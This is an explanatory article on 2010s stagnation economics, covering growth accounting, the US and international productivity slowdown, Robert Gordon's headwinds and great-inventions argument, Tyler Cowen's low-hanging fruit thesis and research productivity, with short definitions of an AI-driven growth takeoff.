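# Stagnation economics in the 2010s and the idea of an AI growth takeoff

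## Growth, productivity and the slowdown that economists were explaining

Stagnation economics is a loose label for arguments, prominent in the 2010s, that rich countries faced a long period of slow growth. Its best-known proponents were three American economists who disagreed about the cause. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that no future inventions would match the great ones of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued that the United States had used up its easy sources of growth. Lawrence Summers of Harvard, a former Treasury secretary, blamed a chronic shortage of demand. The word "stagnationist" covers all three and anyone else who, for whatever reason, expected growth in rich countries to stay well below its twentieth-century rate.

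During the same years, a much smaller group of researchers, many of them publishing outside the leading economics journals, built models in which machine intelligence makes growth accelerate sharply. Both camps made claims about how fast output per hour worked could grow, and for most of the decade the American figures looked much closer to what the stagnationists described.

### Two measures of productivity

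Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a country's output grows by 3 per cent in a year and its hours worked grow by 2 per cent, labour productivity grows by about 1 per cent. Economists watch it closely because people can work only so many hours, so lasting gains in income per head must come mostly from producing more per hour.

An hour of work can yield more for several reasons. Workers may have more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. They may have more schooling or experience. Or the economy may simply get more out of the same people and machines, through better technology, better management or a shift of resources towards more efficient firms. Total factor productivity, or TFP, measures that remainder: the part of output growth that more labour, skill or capital does not explain. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that produces the official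 American figures, has also published it under the name multifactor productivity.)

Growth accounting is the method for separating these sources. Robert Solow introduced it in 1957, and as Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, describe it, the rule is short: multiply the growth of each input by that input's share of national income, and treat whatever growth is left over as a gain in efficiency. Expressed per hour of work:

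growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's income share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's income share × growth of workforce skill)

Suppose output grows by 3.2 per cent in a year, hours by 1 per cent, the capital stock by 4 per cent and an index of workforce skill by 0.3 per cent. Workers receive 70 per cent of income and the owners of capital 30 per cent. Labour productivity then grows by 2.2 per cent and capital per hour by 3 per cent. The growth in capital per hour contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth, and skill contributes 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. The starting figures are made up, but the results match the American averages for 1948 to 2018 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' accounts.

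Nobody observes TFP directly, and the early growth economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) points out that any mistake in counting hours or capital ends up in it. The method also rests on assumptions that hold only roughly: that one stable relationship links inputs to output across the whole economy, that doubling every input doubles output, and that each input earns what it adds to production. Economists still use TFP as their best proxy for technological progress, because labour productivity can rise for less durable reasons. Sytsma (2025) warns in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that a burst of investment can lift output per hour for a while without any improvement in innovation.

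### The record to 2019

Since the Second World War, American labour productivity has alternated between long periods of faster and slower growth. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated average growth for four periods from a single official series covering the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. The last column adds the time output per hour would take to double at each rate.

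| Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2015 (third quarter) | 1.3% | 54 |

Economists never settled on a cause for the first slowdown, but nearly all of them credited the revival of the late 1990s to computers and communications equipment. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, DeLong (2003) predicted that productivity would grow at least as fast over the next ten years or so as it had since 1995. He reasoned that the price of information technology had been falling by 10 to 20 per cent a year for decades, so a constant share of spending would buy ever more of it. The only reason for pessimism he could think of was that governments might fail to set sensible rules for the new markets. Growth fell by more than half within about two years of publication. Forecasts of permanently slow growth,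 which became common a decade later, could turn out wrong in the same way.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth accounting, which uses slightly different break years and a slightly narrower sector, TFP growth fell from 1.7 per cent a year in 1997–2005 to 0.4 per cent in 2005–2018. That drop accounts for 65 per cent of the slowdown. Capital deepening accounts for nearly all the rest, since its contribution fell from 1.3 percentage points a year to 0.7. Workforce skill played no part. In the 1970s slowdown, by contrast, the contribution of capital held up, while TFP growth fell from 2.0 per cent a year in 1960–1973 to zero in 1973–1981.

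Estimates of productivity growth in the 2010s alone vary a good deal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a 2021 article, gave 0.8 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018. That average leaves out growth during 2010, when productivity rose by 3.4 per cent in the aftermath of the recession; including it raises the average to 1.1 per cent. *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, by Çakır Melek and Gallin, also gives 1.1 per cent, for a slightly wider business sector from 2010 to 2019. Syverson, writing in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, put growth at about 1.5 per cent a year for the decade and reported faster growth since mid-2022. All of these figures are far below the pace of 1995–2004, but none belongs in the table above because the sectors, end years and vintages of data differ.

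Other rich countries slowed too. Syverson compared 1995–2004 with 2005–2014 in 30 countries and found lower growth in all except Spain. The average fell from 2.58 to 1.38 per cent a year, and 25 countries still showed a slowdown when the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 were left out. Goldin and colleagues compared roughly 1996–2005 with 2006–2017 in five large economies. In their data, Britain slowed most, from 2.21 per cent a year to 0.45. The United States went from 2.62 to 1.0, France from 1.65 to 0.66, Germany from 1.85 to 0.91 and Japan from 1.68 to 0.85. But Europe had no obvious revival around 2000, and both Europe and Japan were still growing fairly fast in the 1980s, so their path looks more like one long decline than the American pattern of slump, boom and slump.

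Most of the latest slowdown was real, or at least free digital services cannot explain most of it. Some economists suspected that it was partly an illusion, because GDP counts things at the price people pay, and smartphones, search engines and social networks give people a great deal for little or no money. Syverson tested this by working out how much value the statistics would have to be missing. Had productivity kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American output in 2015 would have been, conservatively, $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. His most generous estimate of the extra unpriced benefit from internet access since 2004, which valued all leisure time at the average after-tax wage, was $842 billion, less than a third of the gap. If uncounted digital goods were behind the slowdown, it should also have been bigger in countries with more broadband or larger digital industries,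 but it was not. Goldin and colleagues estimated that mismeasurement accounted for 0.21 of the 1.61 percentage points of productivity growth that the United States lost.

The cause of the slowdown remains unsettled. Goldin and colleagues propose three sensible conditions for any explanation. It has to be big enough to account for a loss of around one percentage point of annual growth. It has to involve something that changed by about 2004 or 2005, when American growth turned down, so the financial crisis of 2007–08 came too late to be the only cause. And it should apply in many countries at once. Slow-moving forces such as ageing don't fit the timing well unless something about them shifted just before the slowdown began. Goldin and colleagues found no single factor that explained the whole slowdown and settled on a mixture, in which weaker capital deepening accounted for 44 per cent of the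 American loss.

### What growth rates do to incomes

Because growth compounds, even a percentage point matters. The number of years an income takes to double is roughly 70 divided by its annual growth rate in per cent, so doubling takes 35 years at 2 per cent and about 54 at 1.3 per cent. Someone who starts work at 20 would see average income double by the age of 55 at the faster rate, but only by 74, after retirement, at the slower one. Doubling in 15 years needs growth of 4.7 per cent a year, far above anything in the table.

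When two growth rates differ, the gap in output widens every year. Çakır Melek and Gallin compare average US growth in output per hour in 1973–95, 1.44 per cent a year, with the 2.84 per cent of 1995–99. Over 20 years, the slower rate raises output per hour by 33 per cent and the faster one by 75 per cent. Syverson makes the same point about the drop in growth after 2004. If growth stayed 1.5 percentage points lower for 25 years, the difference in income per head would reach 45 per cent.

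Income per head is related to output per hour, but it grows more slowly when a population ages and a smaller share of it works. This is why some stagnationist arguments concern workers and hours as much as inventions. American GDP per head grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1999 and by 1.5 per cent from 2000 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. At those rates, it doubles in 29 and 47 years respectively.

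### Takeoff and growth explosion

A takeoff is a rapid, AI-driven rise in the economic growth rate to far above its historical range. The term has no agreed numerical threshold, but a doubling of American productivity growth from 1.5 to 3 per cent a year would not qualify. It would have a large effect on living standards, but would only return growth to about its 1995–2004 rate. Syverson, in his 2026 essay, notes that earlier general-purpose technologies (those, like electricity, that spread across most industries and lead to further inventions in them) added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. He contrasts this with the 5 to 10 per cent a year that some AI enthusiasts expect, a rate that he says no whole economy has experienced. China's catch-up growth arguably came close, so the claim is safest for countries already at the technological frontier,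 which cannot grow by copying others. At 10 per cent a year an economy doubles in about seven years, and at 30 per cent in under three.

A growth explosion is a more extreme and strictly mathematical idea, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Under ordinary exponential growth at, say, 3.5 per cent, output doubles every 20 years. If the first doubling took 20 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years. No physical economy could do that, so the model has to break down somewhere, and the useful question is how far growth would get before something stopped it. An economy could also take off without exploding, for instance by jumping from 2 per cent growth to 20 per cent and staying there.

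### The main texts, 1987 to 2026

- 1987: Robert Solow, *We'd Better Watch Out*, the book review with his remark about computers and the productivity statistics
- 1990: Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*
- 2001: Robin Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*
- 2011: Tyler Cowen, *The Great Stagnation*; Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, *Race Against the Machine*
- 2012: Robert Gordon, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*
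- 2013: Lawrence Summers, speech on secular stagnation at the International Monetary Fund
- 2014: Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *The Second Machine Age*
- 2015: William Nordhaus, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*
- 2016: Gordon, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*
- 2017: Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*; Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*
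- 2020: Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*
- 2021: Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*; Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*
- 2024: Daron Acemoglu, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*; Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*
- 2026: Syverson, *Understanding AI and Productivity*

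## Robert Gordon's case that the great inventions cannot be repeated

Robert Gordon built the most detailed historical case for slow growth. He argued that American living standards rose so fast in the twentieth century because of a cluster of inventions from 1870 to 1900. In his view, many of the improvements they brought could happen only once, and computers had not matched those earlier inventions. He also listed social and fiscal pressures, which he called headwinds, that would hold incomes back even if invention continued at its recent pace.

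Gordon pointed out that economic growth is fairly new. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he traced output per person in the leading economy of each period, Britain until 1906 and the United States after that. Living standards took five centuries to double between 1300 and 1800. The American doubling that began in 1929 took 28 years, and the next one took 31. Since Solow's work in the 1950s, economists had mostly assumed that growth would continue indefinitely. Gordon argued that 250 years of growth, after centuries of almost none, did not guarantee this.

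### Three industrial revolutions

Gordon credits modern growth to three bursts of invention. The first industrial revolution, from about 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and the early railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electric power, the internal combustion engine, running water, indoor plumbing, industrial chemistry, pharmaceuticals, and communication devices from the telephone to the motion picture. The third began around 1960 with mainframe computers and later produced the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

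Gordon ranks the inventions of 1870 to 1900 far above the others because they changed so many parts of life at once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Horses dropped between 5 and 10 tons of manure a day on each square mile of city. By 1929 nearly all urban homes had electricity and running water, and the country had 89 motor vehicles for every 100 households, up from almost none in 1900. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), Gordon called the digital revolution one-dimensional by comparison. It transformed office work, information and entertainment. But, as he argued in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), it had much less effect on construction, manufacturing, mining, transport, education and health care. Even a dramatic improvement in a few industries raises the national average only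 a little.

Many of the older gains also had a natural limit. The share of homes with running water cannot exceed 100 per cent, and neither infant mortality nor the gap between indoor temperatures in winter and summer can fall below zero. Americans went from 75 per cent rural to 80 per cent urban, a shift that cannot be repeated. Travel sped up from the pace of the horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower than the 707 to save fuel. In Gordon's account, only second-round improvements remained after 1970, such as suburban ring roads and central air conditioning in place of window units.

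The productivity record fits this account reasonably well. In Gordon's 2014 figures, which cover the whole economy, including government, output per hour grew by 2.36 per cent a year from 1891 to 1972. Growth then dropped to 1.38 per cent until 1996, recovered to 2.54 per cent until 2004, and fell back to 1.33 per cent until 2013. Gordon attributes the 81 years of fast growth to electricity, engines and their offshoots, and the eight-year recovery to the internet.

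The timing of past growth complicates Gordon's argument. Output per person grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, while electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through American cities, and grew fastest between 1928 and 1950. Gordon calls the slow stretch a puzzle, suspects faulty measurement, and attributes part of the later surge to military production. If the best inventions in history took decades to raise measured growth, then slow growth early in a technology's life doesn't prove that the technology is weak. Gordon replies that the digital revolution ran its course much faster. He wrote in 2014 that offices had reached their modern form by about 2005, and that his own economics department had the same number of support staff doing the same jobs in 2013 as in 2002. One department is weak evidence, but national productivity growth had slowed over the same years.

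The once-only argument also has a gap, because a technology can keep getting cheaper to provide after it reaches the limit of what it can do for people. *No More Growth?*, a reply to Gordon from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this point with his favourite example, aircraft speed. Aircraft stopped getting faster in 1958, yet productivity in aviation rose by about 2 per cent a year from 1973 to 2001, and fares fell. Gordon must also show that making existing things more cheaply adds less to growth than the original inventions did. His evidence for this is the slowdown after 1972, which could have other causes.

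### From the dot-com boom to the 2016 book

Gordon first made the comparison at the height of the dot-com boom, when many commentators expected computers to outdo electricity. Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions*, removed the effect of the business cycle and found no revival in trend productivity growth in the 88 per cent of the private economy outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers. He offered several reasons. More computing power brings diminishing returns, because people have limited time to use it. Much internet spending was defensive, as when the bookseller Borders responded to Amazon, so firms gained more from it than society did. Online shops duplicated mail-order catalogues, and office workers used the web to trade shares and shop during working hours.

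The article looked premature for a few years. Productivity kept growing fast until early 2004, even though investment in information technology fell along with the stock market between 2000 and 2002. By 2014 Gordon accepted an explanation from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, and his colleagues: firms needed time to learn how to use the technology they had bought. But the revival ended, and in 2012 Gordon claimed that the data had confirmed his view. He calculated that an hour of American work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 of output if the slow trend of 1972–96 had continued, and $83.20 if the faster trend of 1948–72 had. The actual figure was $53.90, so the internet boom had recovered about 13 per cent of what the country had lost when the earlier, faster growth ended.

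In the same paper, Gordon described a choice he liked to offer audiences. They could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that could reach Amazon, but give up everything invented since. Or they could have every new device and service up to Facebook and the iPad, but carry in their water by hand and use an outhouse. People laughed because the first option was obviously better.

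The choice shows that most people value one nineteenth-century improvement above a decade of consumer electronics. It can't be used to rank the digital revolution as a whole, because both options include the computers and the web of 2002. It also compares ten years of gadgets with plumbing that took about forty years to reach urban homes, and it measures what people would hate to lose, whereas growth depends on how much each new thing adds. Plumbing is also an odd example of a great invention. The Romans had running water, as Gordon noted in 2014, and American cities got it because they found the money and the political will to lay pipes, so his best-known illustration is at least as much about public investment as about invention.

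*The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) expanded the argument into a history of the American standard of living since the Civil War. In an extract in Bloomberg View, Gordon applied the same reasoning to total factor productivity, which grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. He predicted that the next 25 years would look more like 2004–14 than the faster decade of 1994–2004. Labour productivity had risen by only 0.3 per cent a year in the five years to mid-2015, compared with 2.3 per cent in the dot-com period.

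### The exercise in subtraction

The headwinds are a separate part of Gordon's case. In his 2012 paper, he started with 1.8 per cent, the annual growth of output per person between 1987 and 2007, and subtracted an amount for each of six headwinds. This left growth of 0.2 per cent a year, the paper's most startling number. By his own account, his critics argued about innovation and largely ignored the headwinds.

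| Headwind | Percentage points taken off | Growth left, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (1987–2007 rate) | – | 1.8 |
| Ageing population | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Stalled education | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Globalisation | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Energy and environment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Household and government debt | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Gordon considered the starting rate generous. The years 1987 to 2007 include the internet boom, so projecting that rate forward assumes that something equally productive will soon follow.

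Ageing reduces the average number of hours worked per person. Women raised that average between 1965 and 1990 by moving into paid work. The baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, are now lowering it as they retire, because they no longer work but still count in the population.

Education had been one of the steadiest sources of growth. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from less than 10 per cent in 1900 to about 80 per cent by 1970. The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimated that more schooling added 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1890 and 1970. Then graduation rates stalled, while the cost of college rose much faster than other prices.

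From the third headwind on, Gordon's exercise switches to measuring the incomes of the bottom 99 per cent of the income distribution. Average real household income grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1993 to 2008, but by only 0.75 per cent for the bottom 99 per cent, because the top 1 per cent took more than half of the gains. Gordon subtracted roughly that gap, assuming that inequality would keep rising at the same pace.

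The last three deductions are rougher. He argued that globalisation lowers American wages because imports and outsourcing expose workers to cheaper competitors abroad. Carbon taxes would leave households with less to spend on everything else. Households owed 133 per cent of their disposable income in 2007, and debt has to come down eventually. Consumption must grow more slowly than income while households pay off their debts and the government raises taxes or trims benefits to deal with its own.

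Gordon warned readers not to take the figure of 0.2 per cent literally. He had chosen it for its "shock value", because Britain had grown at about that rate between 1300 and 1700, and he said he could have made the same point with any figure below 1 per cent.

### The 2014 forecasts

Two years later he replaced the exercise with forecasts for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. The numbers differ because each is for the growth of a different quantity.

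| What grows | % a year | Reason for the drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.3 | – |
| Output per person | 0.9 | Hours worked per person fall by 0.4% a year |
| Income per person, bottom 99% | 0.4 | The top 1% takes a growing share |
| Disposable income per person, bottom 99% | 0.2 | Taxes rise or benefits grow more slowly |

The forecast for output per hour is the simplest. Productivity had grown by 1.59 per cent a year since 1972, and Gordon took off 0.27 points for the stall in education. To get from there to output per person he used an identity:

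output per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

Hours worked per working-age person had been falling by about 0.6 per cent a year since 1996, leaving aside changes in unemployment. Gordon assumed a slower fall of 0.4 per cent, partly because some people might return to work as the economy recovered. At his forecast growth rates, output per person would double in 78 years and the income of the bottom 99 per cent in 175 years.

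The forecasts for the top two lines extend trends that anyone can check. The bottom line deserves much less trust, because Gordon originally picked 0.2 per cent for effect and reached it by two different calculations. In 2012 he started from 1.8 per cent and subtracted six headwinds, assuming no slowdown in innovation. In 2014 he started from 2.0 per cent, the average from 1891 to 2007, then subtracted 1.2 points for four headwinds and another 0.6 because innovation had been slower since 1972. He no longer put a figure on globalisation or the environment. The economist William Nordhaus had estimated that three degrees of warming over 70 years would reduce world output per head by about 2.5 per cent, or less than 0.04 points of growth a year.

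The inequality deduction is also shaky, because it requires inequality to keep rising every year rather than just stay high. If the incomes of the bottom 99 per cent grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than the average for 40 years, their share of total income would shrink by almost a fifth. Better data later suggested a smaller effect. Gordon reported in 2018 that, after taxes and benefits, the incomes of the bottom 90 per cent grew 0.33 points a year more slowly than average between 1970 and 2014, and only 0.25 points more slowly after 2000. The gap was presumably smaller for the bottom 99 per cent.

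Even so, early growth was slower than he had predicted. Between 2006 and 2016, two years with similar unemployment, output per hour grew by 0.97 per cent a year. Output per person aged 16 or over, a slightly different measure from the one he forecast, grew by only 0.35 per cent a year.

### Whether the headwinds have anything to do with invention

ITIF objected that only one of the six headwinds, education, affects productivity. Ageing reduces the hours people work, inequality and globalisation affect who gets the income, and debt affects how much of it people can spend. This is mostly right as a matter of accounting, and the subtitle of the 2012 paper, *Faltering Innovation Confronts the Six Headwinds*, had blurred the distinction between innovation and the headwinds. Gordon conceded in 2014 that the subtitle seemed to emphasise a lack of innovation. He moved the headwinds to the front of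 the new paper, gave separate forecasts for productivity and incomes, and complained that none of his critics had denied that the headwinds were serious.

Gordon forecasts that growth in the disposable income of the bottom 99 per cent will fall 1.8 points below its historical average, with slower innovation accounting for a third of the fall. He forecasts a fall of 1.1 points for growth in average output per person, and slower innovation accounts for more than half of that. His productivity forecast is the relevant one for judging whether technology could transform growth, because the headwinds are too small to settle that question. A 0.4 per cent annual fall in hours worked would hardly matter if productivity grew by 10 per cent a year.

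ITIF also accused Gordon of choosing his periods to suit his argument, and pointed out that productivity had grown by more than 3 per cent in both 2009 and 2010. But those were years of recession and rebound, and productivity growth averaged about 0.5 per cent over the next two years.

Another of ITIF's examples supports Gordon's case more than it weakens it, because it shows that an innovation can change daily life and still add little to measured productivity growth. If self-driving cars and smarter roads cut commuting by 30 per cent, and people spent all the time they saved at work, output would be 3.3 per cent higher. Spread over 20 years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The gain would also come from longer working hours, not higher output per hour, a distinction that ITIF accused Gordon of blurring.

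### Robots, big data and AI

By 2014 Gordon's main opponents were Brynjolfsson and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee, who expected digital technology to speed up growth. (Gordon later made a bet with Brynjolfsson about productivity growth in the 2020s.) Gordon questioned whether anything was accelerating, since productivity had grown more slowly in the decade after 2003 than in the decade before. The price of computing and communications equipment, adjusted for performance, had fallen by 15 per cent in 1998 but barely 1 per cent in 2012. He then went through the technologies the optimists mentioned most often.

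Robots did not impress Gordon. General Motors had installed its first in 1961, and by the mid-1990s they were welding and painting cars. Baxter, a $25,000 factory robot that was new in 2012, could do different jobs but could not move around, and Gordon noted that someone had to pack it in a suitcase to get it to a conference. Robots of that time could handle a narrow task in a controlled setting, but none could drive a delivery van, find the right parcel and remember where the customer liked it left. He expected robots with several skills to arrive, but only after "a long and gradual process".

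Gordon saw the use of big data, which he said enthusiasts sometimes called artificial intelligence, as mostly a zero-sum contest in which companies used marketing to take market share from each other. Even where computers did useful work, people had to correct them. At the airline JetBlue, 25 employees monitored the software that set ticket prices and often overrode it. He expected driverless cars to offer commuters little more than the chance to read email on the way to work. Driverless lorries could raise productivity, but driving is only half of a delivery driver's job, and someone would still have to unload goods such as bread and put them on the shelves.

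In the 2016 extract, Gordon made the same argument about jobs. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have been rising and productivity soaring. Instead, unemployment had fallen from 10 per cent in 2009 to 5 per cent in late 2015, and productivity had barely grown. He concluded that robots and AI were arriving at "glacial speed".

Two years later Gordon had softened a little. He described substantial progress in voice recognition and translation, and noted that computers were getting better at legal research and reading medical scans. But he still expected AI to replace jobs gradually, as he thought it had been doing for at least twenty years through websites and automated phone lines. He cited a 2015 Pentagon robotics contest in which the winner took 45 minutes to do chores a person could finish in at most 10. He also cited a 2016 survey in which large companies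 reported that advanced data analysis had changed their revenues or costs by less than 1 per cent.

This was a fair description of the machines of the time, and Gordon was right that firms were adopting them slowly. It is weaker as a forecast, because a robot's performance in 2015 is little guide to how quickly robots will improve, and most of his examples concern physical work, where machines were at their worst. He argued mainly that computers had already transformed office work. That leaves open what would happen if software could do the remaining tasks, such as writing a report instead of only helping a person type it.

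### Mokyr's reply, and whether anyone can forecast technology

Gordon's most persistent critic was Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also taught at Northwestern and later shared a Nobel prize. Mokyr argued that better scientific tools lead to inventions that nobody can foresee. Louis Pasteur, for example, could not have developed germ theory without the improved microscopes of the 1820s. Mokyr pointed to modern tools such as DNA sequencing machines, powerful computers and search engines that made the world's knowledge easy to find. In *The past and the future of innovation*, Mokyr (2018) concluded that there was no technological reason for growth in economic welfare to slow down, and he worried more about institutions.

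Gordon replied with arithmetic in a companion article in the same journal. Mokyr had written that technology might change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years. Productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1865, which multiplies output per hour roughly twentyfold over 150 years. Productivity would have to grow by 6 per cent a year to achieve the same increase in 50 years.

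The calculation shows that Mokyr was making a very large claim if he was talking about output, but he probably wasn't. *Slow productivity growth* (2025), a set of blog notes on Mokyr's article, quotes him complaining of "TFP-fetishism" and describing GDP as a measure designed for a wheat-and-steel economy. If GDP misses most of the benefits of new technology, life could change a great deal without anything like 6 per cent growth. Gordon answered that GDP has always missed much of what inventions do for people, and that it missed far more when electric light replaced oil lamps, or when antibiotics and clean water curbed infectious disease, than when smartphones arrived. Counting all the benefits would therefore make the slowdown look worse.

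Gordon and Mokyr disagreed less about inventive activity than they seemed to. Gordon denied having claimed that everything important had already been invented. The number of American patents rose by 28 per cent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, and he described the pace of innovation as frenetic. But he doubted its effect on productivity. Advances in molecular biology or new materials might be valuable without making the average worker more productive. Solar panels, for instance, cut the labour needed to generate electricity but not the labour needed to distribute it. Mokyr's position has a different weakness, which is that no productivity figure could disprove it because he named no growth rate or date.

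Gordon also rejected the idea that technology is unpredictable. In the 2014 paper he offered five examples of successful foresight:

- In 1863 Jules Verne imagined a Paris of 1960 with petrol-driven cars and electric street lighting.
- In 1875 the inventors of the telephone, the light bulb and the car engine already knew what they were trying to build.
- In 1900 an article in the *Ladies' Home Journal* foresaw air conditioning, ready meals and photographs sent by wire.
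- In 1939 the New York World's Fair displayed television and model motorways.
- In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of machines that learn from experience and make factory workers redundant.

These examples prove less than Gordon wanted. He picked them because they came true, and a proper test would also count failures, such as the 1900 article's prediction of strawberries the size of baseballs. The inventors of 1875 were only a few years from success, so they show that people can foresee what they are about to finish. The designers of the World's Fair correctly predicted further uses of electricity and the car, but Gordon admitted that the fair gave no hint of the computer, the technology behind the third industrial revolution. This is the kind of surprise that Mokyr had in mind.

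Gordon's productivity forecast assumes only that the next 40 years will resemble the last 40, surprises included, so it doesn't depend on foreseeing inventions. That is a sensible default, but it has a poor record at turning points. In 1972, a forecaster who projected the average of the previous eight decades would have predicted growth of 2.4 per cent a year, but the actual rate was 1.6 per cent. In 1996, a forecaster who projected the rate since 1972 would have predicted 1.4 per cent, but growth averaged about 1.9 per cent over the next 17 years, despite the slump after 2004.

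## Tyler Cowen's great stagnation and the evidence that ideas are harder to find

Tyler Cowen made a similar diagnosis in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), before Gordon's 2012 paper, but he expected growth to recover. He argued that Americans had grown rich partly by picking "low-hanging fruit", meaning large gains that took little effort, and that most of it was gone by the early 1970s. Incomes had grown slowly ever since. He complained that both political parties planned as if the easy gains were still there.

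Free land was one of Cowen's easy gains. Settlers and immigrants could farm fertile ground that cost them little or nothing, so output grew without much invention. Another was the large number of bright children who had little schooling. Keeping more of them in school was a cheap way to make the workforce more productive until high-school graduation rates stalled around 1970, as Gordon also noted. The third was technology. Antibiotics, cars, refrigerators, television and air conditioning had transformed daily life, but most households already had them. Apart from the internet, inventions since about 1960 had mostly improved on things people already owned.

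This argument depends mostly on technology, because the timing of the gains from free land and schooling fits badly. Most of the good free land was gone by the early twentieth century, decades before American growth peaked. The stall in schooling fits the 1970s slowdown better, but workforce skill played no part in the slowdown after 2005.

### Median income and the internet

Cowen's main statistical evidence was median income, the income of the household in the middle. It grew quickly in the decades after the Second World War and much more slowly after the early 1970s. Cowen took this as a sign that new ideas were benefiting ordinary people less. The median suits his claim better than GDP per head because a few very high incomes cannot raise it. But it also depends on how a country divides its income, which may have little to do with invention, so rising inequality, one of Gordon's headwinds,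 can explain a good part of the median's slow growth.

Cowen accepted that the internet made people happier but complained that it brought in little revenue and created few jobs. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson (2012), in a review also titled *The Great Stagnation*, called this complaint perverse, since people want revenue and jobs only to pay for things. If technology reduces the labour and capital needed to make what people use, he argued, they can live just as well on less money. Carson concluded that measured growth had slowed because technology was advancing faster.

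Carson's argument works for free services but not for goods that have become cheaper. Statisticians adjust incomes for inflation, so a fall in the price of televisions already raises real median income. They do miss much of the value of things with no price, but Syverson found that the missing value was far too small to explain the slowdown after 2004. Cowen's concern about revenue is also practical, because households and governments have to repay their debts in money.

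Carson also accused Cowen of contradicting himself. Cowen used slow income growth as evidence of slow progress, yet he thought GDP exaggerated growth by counting a lot of wasteful spending. The two claims fit together better than Carson allowed. If some recorded output is worthless, useful output grew even more slowly than the official figures show.

### A temporary stagnation

The subtitle of Cowen's book ends with the prediction that America "will (eventually) feel better". Gordon expected nothing to match the great inventions, but Cowen thought that science would produce new breakthroughs. He couldn't say when, which makes his position more flexible than Gordon's and harder to test.

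Two years later, in *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted that people who worked well with intelligent software would prosper, while many others would see their wages stagnate or fall. Chess was one of his models, because a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone at the time. Gordon was then dismissing robots and big data as slow or unimportant, but Cowen expected intelligent machines to reshape the labour market. He did not expect the typical worker to share fully in the gains, so in his view the great stagnation could end for the economy as a whole and continue for the median household.

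### Measuring research productivity

Economists can test the claim about technology by measuring how much research it takes to keep an industry improving at the same pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for several industries and for the whole American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, in 2020 and became the strongest formal support for the idea that the easy discoveries had already been made.

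Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced it. If 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later the same growth takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $100,000, a $10 billion budget counts as 100,000 "effective" researchers. This method converts spending on laboratories and equipment into an equivalent number of people. It also gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

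They challenged a common assumption in growth theory, that research productivity stays constant. Paul Romer made this assumption in a 1990 model for which he later won a Nobel prize. In his model, a fixed number of researchers can keep the economy growing at a fixed percentage rate for ever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Most growth models of the following decades kept the assumption, partly because it made the mathematics easier.

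Computer chips are the clearest case against constant research productivity. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. Effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at the same rate. If research productivity had stayed constant, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

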